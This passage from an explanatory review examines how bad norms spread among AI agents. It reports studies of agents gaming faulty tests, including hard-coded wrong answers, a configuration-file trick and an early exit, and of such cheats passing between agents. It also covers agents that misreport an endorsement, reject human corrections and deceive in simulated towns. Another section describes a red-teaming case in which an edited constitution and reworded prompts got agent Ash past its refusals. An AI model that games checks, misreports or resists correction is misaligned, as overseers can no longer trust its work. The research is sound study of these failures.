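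### Upvotes on Moltbook

Votes may also influence what agents write next. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on Moltbook, the social network for agents, using data on 148,000 agents and more than a million posts from 27 January to 28 February 2026. For each agent with at least one upvoted post, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma, a running total of approval, and about 35% for those with little. They conclude that upvotes make agents post more, especially popular agents.

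The evidence for this is weak. If votes had no effect and the most popular post came at a random point among an agent's *n* posts, the average share of posts after it would be (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 25% for two posts, 43% for seven and almost 50% for a hundred. Agents with little karma probably post less, so at least part of the decline from 60% to 35% may come from the measure itself. This does not explain a share above 50%, but older posts have had longer to collect votes, so an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one.

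Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with its description of itself. For 71% of 9,214 agents, posts became less similar to that description after the agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and agents whose top posts had more upvotes tended to drift more.

This comparison has no control group either, and agents were drifting anyway. In a separate analysis that did not consider votes, average similarity for agents active for at least a week fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. A craze for trading a token could also explain some of the change. On 9 February, 96% of the posts on Moltbook were machine-readable commands for this trade, which have little to do with most agents' descriptions. An agent that wrote ordinary posts in January and traded tokens in February would seem to have posted more and drifted further after its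 most popular post, even if votes had not influenced it.

A randomised trial that gave some posts an extra upvote could settle the question. It would also help to know whether the agents saw their scores or recorded them in a memory file, since an agent with a fixed model has no other way to react to a vote. Even if no agent reacts to votes on its own posts, votes can shape the population by influencing which posts other agents read and imitate.

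### Learning from other agents' output

When AI agents adapt to or train on one another's output, the information in the whole system can get worse over time. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany call this "collective quality deterioration", according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. They illustrate such risks with imagined scenarios, including a smart electricity grid and a welfare system, so their work does not measure how common the problem is.

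A simple calculation shows how much depends on the check. Suppose that agents reuse solutions from a shared pool. Each time an agent reuses a right solution, it has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and agents never repair a wrong one. An automatic check then admits 90% of right solutions and a share *w* of wrong ones, and the next round draws on whatever the check admitted. As long as *w* is below 0.81, the share of right solutions in the pool settles at

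(0.81 − *w*)/(0.81 − 0.9*w*).

| Wrong solutions that pass the check | Right solutions in the pool in the long run |
|---|---|
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 81% or more | 0% |

The pool gets worse slowly at first and then very quickly, so a check can become much less reliable before anyone notices serious damage. This loss of reliability is likely, because agents reuse the wrong solutions that the check cannot detect. The assumption that agents never repair errors is pessimistic, and even occasional repairs would keep some right solutions in the pool.

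The evidence from real models covers only parts of this process. Wu and Raghunathan note that self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, fails when bad outputs enter the training data. In the rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, facts disappeared over eight retellings, but there was no check between them. Neither study followed a working population of agents that reused one another's output.

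### When selection improves the work

Some of the best results in AI come from producing many candidates and keeping the best ones. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei attributes much of the field's progress to tasks whose solutions are easy to check, because a system can then make many attempts quickly and learn from each. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose changes to programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve uses the same loop of selection and copying, but its evaluator makes it hard for a program to score well by only looking right.

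Such tasks also suit groups of agents. Anthropic finds simple swarms most useful for problems that split easily into parts agents can work on in parallel. Agents struggle more when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

It is uncertain how many tasks have such a check. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for today's coding agents, writing a solution is becoming easier than checking it, a reversal of the usual relationship. Unit tests are easy to run in large numbers, but a program cannot directly measure what a person intends.

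Formal proof is a stricter check than ordinary testing because it establishes that a stated property holds for every input its assumptions cover, not just for selected inputs. Lorica cites lean-zip, a compression program written in the language Lean, whose proof guarantees that compressing and decompressing any data returns exactly the original. An agent could rewrite such a program to run faster, and Lean would reject any version whose proof no longer held. A proof that the database returned what users had stored in it would have ruled out the useless speed-up.

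*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) shows how much a model can gain from training against this kind of check. The reward combined a program verifier's verdict with its explanations of what was wrong, and a separate integrity audit could overrule the verifier. After training, the model solved 93.5% of new coding problems on the benchmark DafnyBench, up from 66.1%, and 100% on the benchmark SWE-Proof, up from 56.3%. It also improved on three other sets of problems, one in a proof language it had never seen, which it probably would not have done if it had only learned to exploit one verifier.

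The audit is needed because a model can learn to satisfy a verifier without getting better at the task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), training made almost 200,000 calls to the verifier for the programming language Dafny. The average reward on validation problems rose sharply to a peak of 0.581, and later training showed signs of over-optimisation. The paper cautions that the reward measures success with the verifier, not necessarily progress on the original tasks.

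When no proof can verify the work, it helps to grade what an agent did rather than what it reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that checking agents' behaviour is often a bigger obstacle than their capability. It describes a training system, Polar, that reconstructs the steps an agent took so that the reward does not depend on a logged summary. The survey also cites a study in which small changes to the software around the models reversed their positions on a leaderboard, so even a careful ranking may partly reflect the test setup.

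In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) show why agents' reports of their own results are not enough. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains when measured directly, and the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

Even a sound check covers only the properties its designers specified. The property that lean-zip guarantees would also hold for a compression program that returned its input unchanged. Agents competing only on speed could settle on that program, so the check would also have to measure the size of the compressed file.

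## How rule-breaking becomes normal in a group of agents

A flawed check can also spread rule-breaking from one agent to another when agents can see its verdicts. In the invented office, the purchasing agent began entering zeros after seeing in the log that the accounts agent's zeros had passed.

### Written rules and observed norms

A descriptive norm is what members of a group can see others doing, as distinct from what a written rule requires. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated descriptive norms from injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. For example, a littered street shows that people drop rubbish there, even if nearly everyone disapproves. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, an online teaching text, a recent replication found that even a single piece of litter can lead people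 to break the norm against littering.

Groups also leave many norms partly unstated. *Reading the Room* (2026) argues that a language model must often learn these norms by watching which behaviour a community punishes, and that the punishment may not reveal which rule was broken. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that newcomers to a population of agents will adopt its norms by watching what it punishes. If so, newcomers who see a forbidden shortcut pass a check will learn the wrong norm.

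Norm drift can happen in four steps. First, an agent breaks a written rule. Second, the system visibly approves the result, for example by marking it as accepted. Third, other agents copy the breach. Finally, agents break the rule on new work without an example to copy. Sociologists describe a similar process in human organisations, where an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

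### The first breach

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested these steps in 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each before running it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to alter or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

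The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round of a longer experiment. About 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid's results below are for that model unless another is named.

Vaid found that agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round the record was empty, so agents had no one to copy, yet 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code would be labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

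A tester could find this first step by giving the same sentence to one agent, so it is not an ecosystem risk. But a first breach is more likely in a group. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one will cheat is about 69%. The starting rate varies by model. Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities to take shortcuts and measured rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

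Agents built on the same model are also unlikely to make independent choices. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. A shortcut that occurs to one agent may occur to many, which can look like copying to someone who sees only the results.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

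In Vaid's teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. A problem that led one agent to cheat probably made its teammates more likely to cheat too, which would widen the gap.

A later experiment removed this difficulty by planting between zero and three accepted cheats in the record.

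| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, so these agents did not wait for a majority, unlike those in the conformity studies. Accepted cheats also raised cheating in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

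How often agents copied a cheat also depended on the cheat itself. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Most experiments used cheats from real agents, so their high copying rates may not apply to every forbidden shortcut an agent comes across.

### Permission or method

An accepted cheat may suggest to a teammate that the group permits the breach, or it may supply a method to a teammate that has found no honest way to pass. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) draws a related distinction between using peers' opinions as information about the right answer and following them as a norm.

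Four conditions from three of Vaid's experiments allow a rough comparison.

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Told that passing code is accepted | 44% | 96% |

In the last condition, the cheat was also labeled as accepted. Information about acceptance alone raised cheating by 38 percentage points, and an example alone raised it by 58. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The 58 points probably overstate the effect of learning the method, since these agents also learned that a teammate had broken the rule, which is itself a descriptive norm.

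Better evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission comes from keeping the code the same and changing only its label. The odds of copying were about 22 times higher when the cheat was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected, its acceptance was marked as reversed, or it had no label. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives this less weight because such reasoning can omit the real cause of a choice.

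Other results support the method explanation. Most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had supposedly rejected it. When Vaid removed the labels from an accepted record, the number of agents that copied fell only from 81 of 84 to 74. Removing the sentence about acceptance instead of the labels reduced it to 68.

A teammate's involvement may be the least important factor in whether an agent uses a cheat. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. So an agent can pick up much of the habit from a record of its own work, although a shared record exposes it to far more cases where an agent first broke a rule.

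Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, measured how closely the model's state resembled its state after reading that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap.

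### Rejections and reversals

Better reviewing should help if acceptance spreads cheating, but it did not eliminate cheating when Vaid tried it. Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves.

That is 34%, compared with 7% for agents working alone and 33% for team agents that had an empty record and had read that passing code would be accepted. How much the rejected cheat contributed depends on which comparison is fairer. Either way, a reviewer that catches nearly every cheat did not bring the rate down to that of agents working alone.

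Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line to the record stating that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The code was still visible, so agents could still see how to cheat even though it was no longer accepted. A note that the test was faulty had a larger effect on some models. It cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was only for information made little difference.

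Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would work better than labelling it.

### Warnings before and after acceptance

Honest agents can also try to stop the spread. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. When the record left the cheat unlabelled, 20% of agents cheated after this warning, compared with about 64% in similar conditions without one. When the record labelled the cheat accepted, 82% cheated after the warning, only slightly lower than the roughly 96% who did without one.

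Vaid concludes that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat and largely fails afterwards. But the experiment varied the cheat's label, not when the warning arrived. It used an unlabelled cheat to represent one that the system has not yet judged.

The number and placement of warnings also mattered. When a record of six teammates contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. But when an honest agent left its objection as a note above its own code in an accepted record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. It made no difference whether the cheater endorsed its own method in the chat. The agents seem to have been influenced more by the system's verdict than by the cheater's opinion.

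These results suggest that a team should give its members a prominent place to object, and time to do so before it accepts a submission. Waiting for objections to every submission will also delay the team's honest work.

### One cheat among 256 agents

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents submitted correct code. The other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. No submission carried a label.

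Each network worked on one of two problems. On the first, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, but there were too few networks to tell whether the pattern of links mattered.

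Some agents cheated without copying another agent. In the first of these rounds, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code, and they made up at most 3% of the agents that were free to choose. Most of the initial 11% must therefore have cheated without seeing a cheat. A likely reason is that they saw honest teammates fail, which showed that honest work would not pass. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of the agents that saw an empty record.

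On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the planted agent cheated in every round. Each agent worked on only one problem, so habits learned on the first can't explain this result, and the reason for it is unclear. All the growth in cheating in the networks comes from a single programming problem, which is weak evidence for any general estimate of how fast cheating spreads.

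### Carry-over to new work

In the last step of norm drift, agents break the rule even with no example in view. Vaid had agents solve one problem while they could see either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then gave them a second problem in the same conversation, this time all with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The gap almost vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the carry-over seems to depend largely on what remains in the context.

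Research on littering suggests that the influence of others' approval may carry over to new situations better than the influence of their example. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* found that reminding people what others approve of reduced littering even in new surroundings, while drawing attention to what others did had a much less general effect. Vaid tested carry-over only with a cheat labelled as accepted, so it is unclear whether an unlabelled one would have had the same effect.

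Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, tested another form of carry-over in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Agents saw cheats only on other problems and had to adapt them. The researchers first trained small open models to cheat, using reinforcement learning with a flawed checker. One model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly added a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Another, based on Gemma 3 12B, mainly ended the test program early with a success signal.

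They then gave other agents 3, 5 or 10 of a cheater's passing solutions as references. A solution counted as a cheat only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the flawed checker and failed a strict one. With ten references, the cheating rates for some of the 14 models were as follows.

| Model of the copying agent | Copied the configuration-file cheat | Copied the early-exit cheat |
|---|---|---|
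| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Small models thus passed a cheat to much stronger ones. The form of the cheat explains part of the variation, because a configuration file looks like ordinary test setup that an agent might want to reuse, while a command to quit early has no obvious connection to the task.

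### Why the two studies rank models differently

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats but Claude did not. Hu and colleagues found that a Claude model copied most often and an OpenAI model hardly copied at all. The two studies tested different models for copying, so their results don't contradict each other. The table also shows large differences among Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6, so knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting its behavior.

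The cheats also differed, because Vaid's agents had to write code that they could see returned a wrong answer, under a rule that named the offence and gave them an honest alternative. An agent that copied a configuration file might not have recognised that as cheating. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may have a low rate because it lacks the skill to copy, not because it objects. That explanation does not fit Claude Opus 5.5, which identified and reported Vaid's faulty test.

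GPT-5.5's rate was also low only on its first attempt, so testing first attempts alone would have missed the later increase. When that attempt failed and the agent received the error report, it used the configuration-file cheat in about 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the number of references.

### When honest solutions crowd out cheats

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a cheat survives after the original cheater has left. They set up chains in which each agent read passing solutions from the agent before it and then wrote its own. Across the full set of tasks, the cheats usually faded as honest solutions diluted them. On hard tasks, several chains kept cheating, and some of those running on Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more as they went on.

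A formula similar to the one for outbreaks explains the difference. Suppose that a small share *x* of the passing solutions are cheats and that each agent reads *k* of them. Its chance of seeing a cheat is then about *kx*. Let *a* be the chance that it adopts a cheat it has seen and *u* its chance of passing honestly. The share of cheats among the next agent's passing solutions is about *kxa*/*u*, so cheating grows when

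*R* = *ka*/*u*

is above 1. With *k* = 5 and *a* = 0.1, *R* is 0.6 on easy tasks where agents pass honestly 80% of the time, and cheating fades. On hard tasks where they pass 40% of the time, *R* is 1.25 and cheating spreads, although the agents are no more willing to cheat. The formula assumes that agents never invent a cheat and that they pick their references at random.

Vaid's experiments are an extreme case, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test, so the only accepted work was the cheat. Accepted cheats would probably spread less easily in ordinary projects, where most tests are sound and honest work can pass.

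As the cheats passed from agent to agent in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, later agents more often added comments justifying the early exit, and the justifications became more persuasive. Solutions from the sixth agent in one such chain led Qwen3-235B to cheat in 65% to 83% of the cases where its first attempt had failed, compared with 9% to 16% for solutions from the original cheater.

Cheating could also spread through plans. When a cheating model wrote plans in plain language for other agents to carry out, up to 41% of tasks ended in a cheat, compared with almost none when an untrained version of the same model wrote them. Agents that assigned work sometimes preferred the cheating model because its record showed many passes. These agents never cheated themselves, but their choices would expose more of the team to the cheater's code.

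Hu and colleagues tried two forms of review. In the first, they asked an agent to check whether its own code solved the problem or bypassed the checker. This reduced cheating in every model, though most still cheated sometimes. In the second, a separate reviewer accepted or rejected each submission. It blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed checker. A visible pass also made agents more tolerant of cheating in Vaid's experiments.

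### A purchasing rule

All of these experiments involved programming with an automatic check. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied a different kind of rule in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose between cheap suppliers and certified ones that cost almost twice as much. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and some also included news about a peer.

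Observed norms can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. Reading that a peer had broken a rule and escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok 4.1 Fast. News of a punishment could have a much larger effect. When enforcement was weak, reading that a peer had paid a fine raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash.

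These agents read a sentence about a peer but never saw its work. They already knew how to break the rule, so they could not learn a method from the sentence, which may be why it had less effect than Vaid's cheats. User pressure had a far greater effect than a peer's example. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the penalty was small, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models.

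### Simulated towns

In a longer study, the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had to earn energy to survive and could vote on new laws. They also had tools for theft, assault and arson, though the rules forbade all three.

*Emergence World*, a report on Emergence AI's website, states that Claude agents were peaceful in their own town but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The figures in the company's paper on the same study, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), make this claim look much weaker.

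| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Grok changed the most, breaking the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in its own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained it. But all the agents in Grok's own town died within about four days, so the two rates come from very different conditions. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while a third committed only three.

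Emergence AI ran each type of town several times and says the overall pattern was consistent, but the published numbers come from one run of each type. The comparison between mixed and single-model groups is therefore based on a single mixed town. Both documents say they draw no causal conclusions about the models.

How well a town appears to follow its rules also depends on which rule a researcher counts. The Claude town had no thefts or assaults but the most confirmed cases of deception, which the rules prohibited too. In 18 instances, an agent there begged others for credits and claimed to have none while its account still held some. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent.

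## How memory keeps bad norms in place

When a program clears an agent's context, the agent loses whatever it learned from its teammates unless someone has written it down. In the invented office, the accounts agent had noted that it was fine to enter zeros for a missing order number, so it kept doing so after the weekend.

### From an event to a rule

Agents regularly condense a session into shorter notes, a step called memory consolidation. An agent that reads such a note usually cannot tell what it leaves out. Suppose agents rewrite the record of the first zeros three times.

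| Version | Text | Lost in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's log | "Halden order has no order number. Mail agent can't find one. Entered zeros to get the payment out today; the check accepted it. Haven't asked the manager." | |
| Session summary | "Halden order had no order number. Entered zeros; the check accepted it." | The rush, the failed search, and the fact that nobody had asked the manager |
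| Memory file | "Zeros are fine when an order number is missing." | The single supplier, and the fact that only an automatic check had accepted the zeros |
| Instruction file | "Company procedure: enter zeros for missing order numbers." | The fact that the agent made up the rule |

The log recorded one doubtful decision, but the last version reads like an order from the manager. By then the agent has entered zeros many times, and the log shows a long run of accepted payments. If the agent checked the log for evidence that the rule was sound, it would mostly find payments it had made by following that rule.

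Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this loop error reproduction. A mistaken rule shapes an agent's work, and the agent then derives a new rule with the same mistake from the record of that work. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. This is weak evidence that the old bad rules caused the new ones, because hard tasks could produce both.

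A single event can start the loop. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases and their ratings, and tested it after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs included a recent case in which the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The link to that one refund is inferred from the logs, and the simulation used ten test questions.

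The same researchers had a coding agent summarise lessons from ordinary programming tasks over three rounds. With these lessons in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% with no memory. The researchers did not test neutral notes of the same length, so the longer prompt, rather than the lessons, could explain some of the drop.

Rewriting can damage correct notes too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, then gave it the right solutions to summarise. When it summarised them all at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved only about half of them after ten rounds. In a repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles, the drop was smaller, from 58.5% to 38.5%. The model had grouped unrelated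 puzzles and left out the conditions for applying a lesson, much as the accounts agent left out the single supplier.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, shows how such errors develop among agents that work together for months. Its 27 agents pursue shared goals for eight hours a day. Kozobarich explains in the *Asterisk* magazine article *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent consolidates its memory after 40 actions and summarises its memory file when it gets too long. Agents often catch mistakes within a session by checking their action logs, but after several summaries only the conclusion is left.

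In one project, the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits, then offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents took it as an endorsement and wrote in memory that all future messages should mention the endorsement. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

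Corrections from people did not always reach the memory files. During a game with hidden saboteurs, the agents voted out a player that had had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded that the player had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Another time, they spent a day searching for a document that did not exist and rejected the human correction as an attempt to deceive them. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised the rejection as the moment when agents chose their shared experience over official statements. A newcomer that read this history could learn to distrust human corrections.

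Kozobarich picked these episodes as an observer of the project, so they do not show how often memory goes wrong. The agents also had unusually open-ended goals and few outside checks on what they wrote.

### How a claim gains authority

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often consolidation hides the source of a claim. They added claims to 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and phone service, writing two versions for each claim. In one version, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a third-party report, a tool result or the agent's own suggestion. Seven kinds of claim gave 350 pairs. The agent then faced a task that it could complete only by recalling the claim, and it should have used the claim only if the user had stated it. For example, an outside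 report might give the user's home city, and a later task might ask the agent to update the user's profile.

The researchers tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and upgraded 17.8%, storing them as if they had more authority than they did. They therefore upgraded more than two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in the remaining one the model stored none of these claims. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate of upgrades, 5.2%, largely because it stored few unauthorised claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 30.4%.

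Zhan and colleagues then gave the models ready-made memories to act on.

| Form of the memory | Prohibited action taken | Permitted action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in ordinary words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim without its source, plus a label stating its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
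| Claim with its source, plus the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two rates in the first row had to be close, because the authorised and unauthorised notes were identical. The second row is more worrying, because models often acted on a claim even when the note attributed it to someone else. The general warning made models act less often on both authorised and unauthorised notes, so it reduced useful work as much as harm. Models could reliably tell the two apart only when they had the label.

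Each claim in the tests went through consolidation only once. An agent that rewrites its memory every day has many more chances to lose a claim's source.

### Where agents keep what they learn

A bad norm can end up in several kinds of store, and some are much harder to correct than others.

| Store | Who can write | Who reads | How to remove an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory file | The agent, and anyone who can persuade it to write | The same agent in later sessions | Delete the line and any copies in daily logs |
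| Configuration file | The owner, and often the agent | The same agent in every session, as instructions | Restore the earlier text, if someone notices the change |
| Shared record | Every agent in the team, and the automatic check | The whole team | Delete or reverse the entry, then find agents that have copied it |
| Skill library | Agents that save or import procedures | Any agent with a similar task | Withdraw the skill and anything agents built from it |
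| Training data | The developer, who may collect agents' past work | Every copy of the later model | Filter the data and train the model again |

Configuration files are especially risky because agents read them as instructions every time. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that stored a planted idea there passed it on about three times as often as those that put it in another file. Vaid's experiments showed that shared records reach more agents.

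Saved skills can carry a flaw into tasks they weren't designed for. Shao, Ren and colleagues had agents create a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these, the stored tool itself was unsafe. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it.

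Training data is the hardest memory store to clean, because nobody can find and delete a single lesson from a trained model. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks and found that safety declined in all of them, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour.

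### An editable constitution

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports on two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make a small group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email, a shared chat server, unrestricted access to their own machines and permission to edit all their files. The set-up departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep strangers from messaging an agent directly. The researchers wanted to learn which failures were possible, so their cases don't show how often those failures happen.

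The most elaborate memory attack used a document outside the agent's machine. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server and to save a link to the document in Ash's memory file. The researcher could still edit the constitution, and later added "holidays" with instructions for each. On one holiday, agents were supposed to trick other agents into shutting down.

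Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. It sent manipulative emails to another agent and removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. An owner who inspected Ash's memory file would have seen the same harmless-looking link throughout.

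Another case shows how hard it can be to remove something from memory. A researcher complained that Ash had published people's names and demanded that it delete them. Ash removed the names from its memory file and daily logs and said that the record was gone. But the names were still in its current context, and another researcher soon caught it recognising one of the people.

### When norms last and when they fade

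Bad norms often disappear when an agent's context is cleared. Vaid tested new agents that were given only a predecessor's notes. They cheated in 39% of cases when the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% when the predecessor had seen an empty record. This 7-point difference is less than a fifth of the 38-point effect that Vaid found within a single conversation.

With 168 agents in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7 points, although the result is also compatible with a true gap of about 17 points. The test covers only one handover to a different programming problem, so it does not show what happens when an agent doing the same job reads a note like "zeros are fine" every day.

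A study with more explicit memories found a much larger effect. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 210 workplace tasks and varied the contents of their long-term memory. Cautious memories recorded good results from following procedures. Adverse memories contained resentment towards the user, or precedents for acting before getting approval. Unsafe behaviour was 33.5 percentage points more common with adverse memories than with cautious ones, and all six models differed in the same direction. Because the researchers planted these memories, the study shows how much a bad norm can affect behaviour once it is in memory, but not how often agents would write one themselves.

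These results suggest that a norm lasts when, and only when, an agent writes it down as a general rule, the program loads it automatically, and it fits the next task. Agents in the AI Village write guides and lists of lessons that they rarely reread, and later rediscover the same lessons. Rarely rereading old files would also protect them from a bad rule saved there.

Memory also keeps good norms in place. GPT-5.2 behaved unsafely in 30.0% of runs in *Workerville* when its memories were mixed, but in only 13.9% when they were cautious. Adding a supportive supervisor and careful colleagues to an agent with adverse memories raised unsafe behaviour by 14.5 points. Luo and colleagues could not explain this result by analogy with human workers.

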